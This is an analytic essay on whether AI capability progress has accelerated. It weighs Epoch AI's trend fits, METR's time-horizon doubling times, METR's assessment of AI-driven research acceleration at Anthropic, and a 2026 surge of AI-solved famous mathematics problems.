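Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways to check that the result did not depend on any one of them. The first used only models that set a record, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the record as it stood each day. The fourth also used daily values but joined successive records with sloping lines instead of steps, because frequent small releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

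Epoch AI compared the curves using *expanding-window cross-validation*. For ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far later scores were from the curve's forecasts. It repeated this, adding one observation each time, until it reached the end of the data. The main measure was the typical error over the next six months, a horizon it chose in advance.

Testing curves on later data suits a forecaster better than comparing their fit, because a flexible curve can follow the noise. Suppose a quantity starts at 0 and rises by 10 a year, and noisy readings in years 0 to 3 are 0, 11, 19 and 32. A cubic curve passes through all four readings, while the best straight line misses them by up to 1.7. But for year 4, when the true value is 40, the cubic forecasts 58 and the line forecasts 41.5.

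Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts on ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index taken together. In these trends, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. These conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data.

Epoch AI chose the categories with hindsight, which gives the split an advantage that more data won't remove. Nobody forecasting in June 2024 could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because none had come out. The forecasts also overlap, so there are far fewer independent tests than forecasts. For example, a strong model released in late 2025 affects the score of every window that ends in the six months before it.

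The study left the growth rate uncertain because, on each metric, several accelerating curves did about as well as the best one. Curves that agree for six months can diverge widely later. If the record score is rising at 14 points a year and that rate holds, it gains 7 points in six months. If the rate instead increases by 3 points a year every year, the score gains 7.4. A single model's score is uncertain by about 3 points either way, which is too much to tell the two curves apart. After three years they differ by 13.5 points, almost a year of progress at the original rate.

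### METR's doubling time

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons with 228 tasks instead of 170. The table gives the doubling time in days.

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The doubling time is six or seven months when measured over the whole record, a little over four months since 2023, and three months since 2024. Either a sudden break in the trend or a smooth acceleration would make growth look faster from later start dates.

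Changing the tasks alone cut the post-2023 doubling time by a fifth. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Still, the speed-up also appears with the old tasks, so the new ones did not cause it.

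A test in a forum post measured how much the bend depends on particular models. It deleted a random fifth of METR's record-setting models, refitted the bent and straight lines, and repeated this a few thousand times. Half of the break dates fell between late February and early May 2024, although one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. This makes it unlikely that one or two odd models produced the bend, but the test can't detect an error that affects all the models.

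Other fits to METR's data are less decisive. Epoch AI put the break in October 2024 and the speed-up at only 40%. Korenblit put the break in early 2024 and, in a forecast combining a trend with a break and one without, gave the trend with a break 64% of the weight, which Korenblit calls "a lean, not a clear win". *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* is more sceptical still. All of METR's own figures show faster growth since 2024, but METR's data alone can't establish whether it came from a break.

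### A one-off gain from reinforcement learning?

Progress may have sped up because developers found a new training method and scaled it up quickly while it was cheap. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, using ten times as much adds 9% to the total cost. If it takes half the budget, using ten times as much adds 450%. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicts that progress will slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027. It estimates that the time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

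Even a temporary speed-up would have a lasting effect. By the post's arithmetic, if time horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years, they would end up about ten times as long as if they had doubled every seven months. Progress would then return to its old rate but stay two years ahead of the old trend. In the terms used for the other technologies, this would be a jump spread over two years.

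Epoch AI's first study used data only up to December 2025, so ECI scores from 2026 provide a test of its two rates. The table starts from the study's last record, set by Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and extends it at each rate. The actual scores come from Epoch AI's later data.

| Date | Latest record-setting model | Forecast at 8.3 a year | Forecast at 15.5 a year | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
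| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 154.9 | 156.4 | 156.2 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 155.5 | 157.6 | 158.6 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 156.6 | 159.7 | 161.7 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 157.7 | 161.7 | 162.5 |
| 31 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 159.6 | 165.2 | 162.5 |

Forecasts at the old rate were too low every time, as expected after a regime change, while forecasts at the faster rate were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. This comparison is better evidence than the original fit because the scores arrived after Epoch AI had estimated the rates. The first four rows slightly favor the faster rate because a model had just set a record on each of those dates.

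The last row could be the start of the predicted slowdown, but it isn't unusual yet. The record had stood for 83 days by the end of August and was 2.7 points below the reasoning trend. Two earlier records since September 2024 lasted 96 and 104 days, and the second was 2.4 points below trend when Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it.

Later time-horizon data are evidence against one version of the one-off reading. Before proposing their two S-curves, Ge and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to METR's data and put its inflection point at 6 June 2025. If that curve were right, the time horizon would have grown by fewer minutes each month after that date. Instead it rose from about two hours in April 2025 to five in November and about 12 in February 2026.

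METR's chart can't test their other forecast, that gains from reasoning would pass their inflection point in June 2026. Nguyen and Fithian report that the chart ended with Claude Mythos in May, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

There are hints of a slowdown at higher reliability. A comment under *METR Time Horizons* points out that the length of task models complete with 80% probability seems to have returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reads the same data differently, placing Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the faster trend at 50% reliability and on it or slightly below at 80%. A one-off gain therefore remains possible, but on ECI the faster pace had lasted about two years by June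 2026.

### Did only checkable tasks speed up?

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI notes that the three metrics that sped up are concentrated in these areas, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's tasks are also scored by computer, and METR found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. This lower level of ability doesn't show that agents are improving more slowly at such work. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but steady exponential growth would not show a change in pace in 2024.

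WeirdML does not fit this explanation neatly, because a computer can check its answers too, yet its trend shows no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models to work within WeirdML's tight limits on attempts and tools. If so, being easy to check was not enough to speed up progress on a task, and the gains came on the kinds of task that developers trained models to do.

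WeirdML shows no break, but this is weak evidence either way because the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses language models' estimates to convert the scores into human working time, and finds one steady doubling time of 4.8 months from June 2023 to February 2026. That is close to METR's rate since 2023, which suggests that progress on these tasks was already fast, rather than that recent progress was slow.

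The time horizon on WeirdML doubled about every four months up to and including o1-preview, the first reasoning model in the series, and about every six and a half months afterwards. This pattern could result from a jump at o1-preview, but not from a lasting rise in the rate of progress.

### Could the measures share an error?

ECI and the time horizon may share a fault, and the mathematics index may share it too, because it covers many of the same models and uses some of the same benchmarks as ECI. The accurate forecasts for 2026 would not reveal such a fault, because a scale that exaggerates progress would exaggerate it in 2026 as well.

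In METR's data, the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes can't explain the whole speed-up, because growth stayed fast after the best models passed 30 minutes. The time horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling every 113 days. A difference between METR's short and long tasks might still explain this later growth.

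Newer benchmarks are the main suspected source of distortion in ECI. One reanalysis found that scores on benchmarks released since 2024 rise about 1.5 times as steeply with capability as scores on older ones. ECI's method includes a penalty that lowers its estimates of steep slopes, and without that penalty the ratio is about two. If two is right, ECI overstates recent progress relative to earlier progress by about a third. The near-doubling that Epoch AI first reported would then shrink to a speed-up of about 40%, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for METR's time horizon.

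## Did Anthropic's progress speed up in late 2025, and did AI cause it?

The 2024 speed-up was in the record across all companies. A later one, from about October 2025, concerns only Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR also judges that AI is now responsible for most of the increase. The evidence for a speed-up is fairly good, but outsiders can check much less of the evidence about its cause because Anthropic redacted most of it.

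### What METR saw and what readers can see

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. It spent eleven weeks there, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

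*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records for this assessment and did not try the unreleased models itself. METR did separately test one of them, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that appears in the assessment as "Model 3 Early", and found it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers (METR, 2026). That judgment rests partly on information from Anthropic, but it gives the data point for that model some support from outside the company's own benchmarks.

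Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists the main redactions as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers lack the material to choose between them.

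One redaction is especially awkward because it hides a rival explanation for the speed-up. In the published text, a researcher at Anthropic gives a "favored interpretation", but it is blacked out except for a note that it is a factor other than AI.

### How firm is the figure of 1.9?

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's technical reports, describes AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link the internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. To detect a speed-up, Anthropic splits the scores at a chosen earlier model, fits a straight line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

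METR split the series at October 2025 and estimated that progress since then has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Unreleased models are plotted at the date when most Anthropic employees could use them, which is roughly comparable to a public release date.

The interval is well clear of 1, the value for no change, but Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the method. When METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. On both AECI and ECI, the distances between models depend on such assumptions.

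The problem gets worse near the top of the scale. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and most were already below Claude Mythos Preview's level in difficulty in April 2026. On the S-curve that ECI uses, a rise from 95% to 97% on a benchmark counts for nearly seven times as much capability as one from 50% to 52%. A few questions or wrong answer keys can therefore change a strong model's score a lot.

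The ratio also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the lower ratio one of the main limits on the finding.

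Anthropic catching up with the industry's record could produce a gap of this size. Suppose the record rises by 15 points one year and 21 the next, a ratio of 1.4. If Anthropic starts the second year 6 points behind the record and ends it level, its own models gain 27 points that year, 1.8 times the old rate. Brinsa reports that METR itself pointed to a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025.

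Most of the METR team, which also had evidence beyond AECI, still settled on "about twice", though the team said that 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. The public figures alone probably support a lower ratio, between 1.4 and 1.9, and a value close to 1 remains possible.

An earlier forecast gives a little more reason to think that something changed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The main estimate was higher than that, even though Greenblatt already believed that AI was helping.

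### A jump at Mythos Preview, a faster slope, or both?

Much of the argument depends on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post that reads the scores off Anthropic's chart, puts Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161. Anthropic's slope ratios at that point ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on the analysis. The high end shows how unreliable the method is when the later line has only a few months of data, because one strong model can then determine the whole slope.

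In a post from that spring, Todd listed four things that could explain Mythos:

- It could be a fluke, or Anthropic could be catching up after lagging on ECI.
- Anthropic could have made an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large.
- Models could be learning general skills for long tasks, which would make scores on such tasks rise ever faster.
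- AI could have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they made progress three times as fast.

Todd found the first two most plausible. Either would produce a jump, since a company can catch up only once and cannot keep making unusually large increases in compute. The other two would produce a lasting change in slope.

The scores available then fit a jump better than a faster rate of improvement. The line Anthropic fitted to its frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, which put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the line. If all of Anthropic's models had been improving at twice the old rate since October, Opus 4.7 should have been further ahead. But Opus 4.7 was a smaller model than Mythos Preview and set no record, so the two models differ in size as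 well as date.

There is also some evidence that Anthropic was catching up with the rest of the industry. Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's earlier trend but close to the faster industry trend that Epoch AI had estimated in 2025. The industry trend implied a score of about 159 for that date, and outside estimates that convert Mythos Preview's score to the public index put it at about 161. Todd heard that the 161 figure was slightly too high.

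Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. After a one-time jump, the later models' scores would have run parallel to the old trend, but they kept moving further from it. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR also considered a lasting change more plausible once it had the newer unreleased scores.

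A rough calculation supports METR here. Suppose the index rises by 15 points a year, plus a single jump of 6 points halfway through the last year. If models are evenly spaced over time, fitting a line that bends at the start of that year gives a later slope of about 22 points a year, or 1.45 times the earlier one. A jump of that size can therefore produce a good part of the apparent acceleration. The jump would have to be about 12 points to produce a ratio of 1.9, which is well above any estimate for Mythos.

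But ruling out a jump with no change in slope does not rule out a jump followed by a faster slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart several ways, with no trend lines, with public models only, and with each size of model separately. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the points quite well. The ratio was 1.69 when the faster slope started ten weeks after Anthropic's staff got an early Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect their research.

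The next table compares the descriptions, taking the old rate as 15 points a year.

| Description | Rate after the change | What it implies about the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Jump at Mythos only | 15 points a year | one large gain, then the old pace |
| Jump, then a faster slope | about 25 points a year | part of the gain will not repeat |
| Faster slope since October 2025 | about 29 points a year | the whole gain is the new pace |

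The last two differ by only about 4 points after a year, and the scores may be too uncertain to tell them apart. A forecaster can leave open which of the two is right. It matters more whether there was a steeper slope at all, because that makes a difference of 10 points or more within a year.

The unreleased models also add less evidence than their number suggests. dprkay points out that two of them, Model 2 and Model 3 Early, share dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points away from them, so each pair looks like two versions of the same underlying model. If so, each pair is closer to one observation than to two. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, although it did far better on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers (62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview).

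dprkay ends up thinking that METR's doubling is right for the present but recent, and that the rate for much of 2026 was nearer 1.5. The same comment allows that the pattern may be noise that happens to match what people expected to see.

### The same training method, arriving late?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's report with a different account of the timing. This account starts from the earlier speedup in frontier AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates that speedup to April 2024, while nostalgebraist places it somewhat later, around the first reasoning models.

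In nostalgebraist's reading of the ECI data, which looks at each company separately, the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. They began to improve about twice as fast, overtook the rest and held the record for a while, so the industry's trend nearly matched OpenAI's. Anthropic's models didn't speed up this way until late 2025, and the change is visible in the public index without AECI or any unreleased model. As far as the sparse data show, Anthropic's slope also doubled suddenly, with a roughly straight line before and after. Its slope before doubling was slightly higher than OpenAI's had been before 2024, so it was also slightly higher afterward, which let Anthropic catch up and take the lead.

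People credited the first break to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, since the coding agents of 2024 were too weak to speed up research. They credited the second to coding agents. If these were separate causes, nostalgebraist asks, why has the frontier not sped up twice, to four times its original rate? Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. The simplest explanation would be that both breaks have the same cause, which affected Anthropic later.

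This is a staggered adoption comparison like the ones economists made for container ports, with two companies instead of 157 countries.

| Rate compared with the company's own previous rate | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| After the 2024 break | about 2 times | no visible change |
| After late 2025 | no visible further change | about 2 times |

The most informative case is OpenAI after late 2025, when its researchers also had capable coding agents. If such agents were enough to double a company's progress, OpenAI's models should have sped up a second time. If the cause was a training method that OpenAI already used, its models should have kept improving at the same rate, and by nostalgebraist's account they did.

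The different dates also rule out an industry-wide change, such as a new generation of chips, which should have affected both companies at about the same time. A kink in the ECI scale should have affected them at the same score, but OpenAI's models sped up at roughly 130 and Anthropic's at roughly 150. The remaining explanations are particular to each company.

The comparison has a serious gap, though, because it needs an adoption date from outside the series. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break in its trend. OpenAI's speed-up came with its first reasoning models or before them. The late-arrival account therefore holds only if Anthropic was slow to use the method at large scale. The date it reached that scale is not public, and inferring it from the bend in the curve would assume the conclusion.

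OpenAI's steady slope could also reflect two changes that cancelled out. If the gains from reasoning training were fading in 2026, as some forecasters had predicted, growing help from AI could have kept the overall rate of progress about the same. Anthropic's staff may also have had better agents or used them more, which would make OpenAI a poor control. OpenAI's internal data on how its researchers use AI are relevant, but comparing two companies with noisy scores isn't enough to confirm or rule out either explanation.

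METR's position is closer to nostalgebraist's than the dispute suggests. Both think that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. METR's figure of about 80% is for the acceleration as of October 2026, so they could agree on what started the speed-up and disagree only on what has kept it going.

On METR's account, though, one cause replaced another while the trend line stayed roughly straight. That is possible, but it requires a coincidence that the late-arrival account does not. OpenAI stayed on a faster trend for about two years after such a change, so we don't yet need a second cause to explain Anthropic's first year on one.

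METR could test this. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but a company can move compute to reinforcement learning from other training without changing how fast the total grows. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic supplied figures on reinforcement learning and on the compute used in each area of training. If the late-arrival account is right, those figures should show a large shift towards reinforcement learning in 2025. METR has seen them and still credits AI. Its conclusion deserves some weight, but outsiders cannot repeat the check.

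### Can AI account for 80% of the speed-up?

If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate. METR calls the 80% figure subjective and substantially uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says METR's reasons for believing AI explains most of the current pace were redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

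Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls in October, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

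Cotra calculates how much AI would have to speed up algorithmic progress to double the overall rate of progress. AI capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If algorithms normally supply between half and two-thirds of progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must run 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times to allow for some uncertainty.

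Algorithmic progress needs both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute is fixed, making progress 2 to 3 times faster requires the work to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the pace takes more help than starting it. Cotra estimates that the work must speed up about 10 times, and notes that this closely matches the staff's figure of 12.

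The match depends on the poll being accurate. When Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos made them 4 times as productive, Greenblatt estimated the true figure at about 1.6, and an earlier METR study had found that programmers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. If October's figure of 12 is overstated by the same proportion on a log scale, the true figure is about 2.3.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's for turning such a figure into progress:

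software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI, and R&D compute is the computing power used to test ideas, not to train the final model. If compute is fixed, making labour 2.3 times as productive speeds up software progress by a factor of about 1.6. Using Cotra's range for the share of progress that comes from algorithms, total progress would be 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as before, which is 30 to 40% of the increase needed to double it. Taken at face value, the figure of 12 would make total progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast, more than METR observed, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. The public evidence is not enough to choose between these estimates, and 80% lies well inside the range they span.

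A small experiment gives firmer evidence of a gain. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. With Fable 5, people took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment rules out the possibility that keener or better programmers chose the newer model. But this was a pilot with one easily measured task, and it compared two AI models, so it does not show how fast people would have been without either.

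Tadepalli objects that if AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has good reason to buy more compute to test their extra ideas, and some of the faster progress then comes from the compute. Tadepalli concludes that this cuts AI's share to less than half. This roughly matches the formula, in which labour accounts for 55% of the gain if labour and R&D compute both grow by the same factor, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. METR's confident statement about training compute doesn't resolve this, because compute for experiments is a separate input.

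If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had produced more ideas worth testing, then AI indirectly caused the part of the gain that came from that compute, just as unit drive caused some of the factory rebuilding that followed it. But a forecaster who wants to know whether the acceleration will continue should still count the compute separately, because Anthropic has to pay for it and could run short.

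The public evidence seems to support a share anywhere from a third to four-fifths. More data on the slope could narrow that range. Since each better model should help researchers more, AI-driven progress should keep getting faster unless ideas become harder to find at the same rate. A one-time change in Anthropic's training method should instead produce a single bend followed by a straight line. A second bend in Anthropic's scores, to more than twice the old rate, would support METR's account, while a long straight stretch would support nostalgebraist's.

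### A threshold that Anthropic expects to pass

Anthropic has its own definition of a dramatic acceleration, set out in the safety policy in force since July 2026. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets the threshold when it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. This baseline is stricter than METR's, which averages progress over nineteen months, including Anthropic's slow stretch.

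In August Anthropic's public risk report called the speed-up from AI significant but put it at less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but with this much uncertainty it means almost nothing whether the estimate falls just above or just below 2, and the public wording made it sound like a finding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

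In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it might imminently meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended version on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this claim on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

This is a forecast by a company that knows what its next models can do and has seen everything it redacted from METR's report, so it is some evidence of a regime change. A false statement in a securities filing can also be expensive. But a company about to sell shares may gain from telling investors that its progress is speeding up, and a company that wants to look careful may prefer to declare a threshold met too early rather than too late. The declaration also came five days after METR's report and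 draws on much of the same internal data, so the two are not independent confirmations. It adds no data point to the AECI series, but it can be checked against later scores. At twice the old rate, Anthropic's best score should rise by about 30 points over the following year, so a rise of 20 would mean the expectation was too high.

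## Do measures outside the benchmarks show the same change?

ECI, AECI and the time horizon all come from tests written to score AI models. If AI progress really sped up, measures not designed to score AI should eventually change too. Those in mathematics have changed enormously. The evidence from AI companies' own research is mixed, and American productivity has hardly changed.

### A third of the famous problems in six months

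At the start of December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. People and AI models had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spaced.

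The natural null model is a Poisson process, in which solutions arrive at random but at a steady average rate. The chance of exactly *k* solutions is then

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

where λ is the expected number. At the record rate of four a year, λ is 2 for half a year, and the chance of 32 or more is about 2 × 10⁻²⁷. Even this is generous to the null model, because the average before 2026 was under one a year.

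Ranking problems by mentions could have distorted the comparison by leaving out older successes. A problem solved in 1995 has had little reason since then to appear in papers as an open question. But the omissions would have to be huge to explain the difference. Even if the count missed nine out of ten solutions in the record year, the true record would be 40, λ would be 20, and the chance of 32 or more would still be only 0.8%. Mentions can also rise because a problem has just been solved, so a fair ranking has to use papers from before the wave.

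A different ranking gives a similar result. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, which language models judge by comparing them in pairs. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 90 of ProofAtlas's 500 among them. OpenAI therefore released results on 18% of the list at once, though some cover only special cases. Of the 372 problems, 63% have full solutions and another 27% have solutions only in special cases.

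AI models also did more than find counterexamples, which can disprove a conjecture without much theory. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's release, the share was 21%.

### Solutions that come in clusters

The Poisson calculation also assumes that solutions are independent, and these are not. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other results from the same release. Four more papers cite its work on the Riemann zeta function. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems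 that "could not be farther apart".

Lists of problems also double-count some results. ProofAtlas gives a subproblem its own rank if it matters in its own right. OpenAI's October result showed that the zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where they might lie, which the Riemann hypothesis implies. If the hypothesis were proved, a list that includes both questions would count two solutions, even though that proof alone would have settled both.

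We can allow for this by supposing that solutions arrive in groups, while keeping the average at four a year.

| Problems solved per group | Groups needed for 32 | Chance in half a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 4 | 8 | 1 in 16 million |
| 8 | 4 | 1 in 7,500 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 in 140 |
| 32 | 1 | 1 in 17 |

Dependence changes the probability enormously, so the figure of 10⁻²⁷ isn't reliable as a literal estimate. But the null model fails even with dependence, so the rate at which people solve famous problems has changed. The last row requires an event that solves 32 famous problems together about once every eight years, and no such event occurred in the 34 years before 2026.

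### Why mathematics can't date a change in AI

Part of the increase comes from which problems AI companies and their users chose to give the models. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes the new routine, in which people pick a problem that a respected mathematician has published, paste it into a chatbot with some encouragement, and wait an hour or two. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao complaining that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it first.

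Famous problems have therefore become something like a benchmark, and Epoch AI runs an actual one with 50 open problems. It credits a solution to AI only if AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas, and it excluded one case because the human authors could not clearly separate their own reasoning from the model's. This strict rule is right for measuring what AI can do alone, but whether mathematics sped up doesn't depend on who had the idea.

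The top 100 is a poor guide to mathematics as a whole because effort was concentrated on it. OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems and released results on 372, or 9%, well below djbinder's 32%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since djbinder's covers several months and every company. But effort alone does not seem to explain the successes. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost $100 to $1,000, though the zeta function result probably needed far more. Mathematicians had already put much more effort than that into most of these problems.

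Steady progress in AI can also produce a burst of solutions. Suppose the difficulty of 100 problems follows a bell curve, and AI ability rises by half a standard deviation every six months. If ability starts three standard deviations below the average difficulty, AI solves 0.5, 1.7, 4.4, 9.2 and 15 new problems in the first five half-years. The number solved per half-year rises thirtyfold in two years, although ability improves at a constant rate. The same threshold effect made language models' abilities seem to emerge suddenly. The wave of solutions in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI itself sped up again that year, and it can't confirm that AI sped up in 2024.

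The count is also of little use for judging whether the pace will last, because the list is finite. If AI and its users solve 32% of the remaining problems every six months, the number solved in each period falls from 32 to 22 and then to 15, even with no loss of ability. They will finish the list in about thirteen months if they keep solving 32 every six months. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned in September that people were using up good open problems in a non-renewable way. He pointed out that anyone can invent new questions, but we learn nothing from most of them. Forecasters could better judge whether the pace will last by tracking problems that mathematicians pose from now on, or a list of less famous ones fixed in advance.

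### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgment

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated METR's time horizons with much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, citing The Information. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

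A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. It lies between METR's January estimates of 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. So the faster pace seems to have continued, with no clear sign of a slowdown or a second acceleration. This result has some value because METR's older tasks had become too easy to show whether growth was continuing.

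The growth rate of METR's time horizons is also more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow, equivalent to about four months of progress at the current pace. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%.

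If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers, this would bias the trend as well. The recorded times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, so recent models would have longer time horizons than METR reports, and true growth would be faster. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

The new tasks that need judgment are closer to ordinary research because people have to score the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

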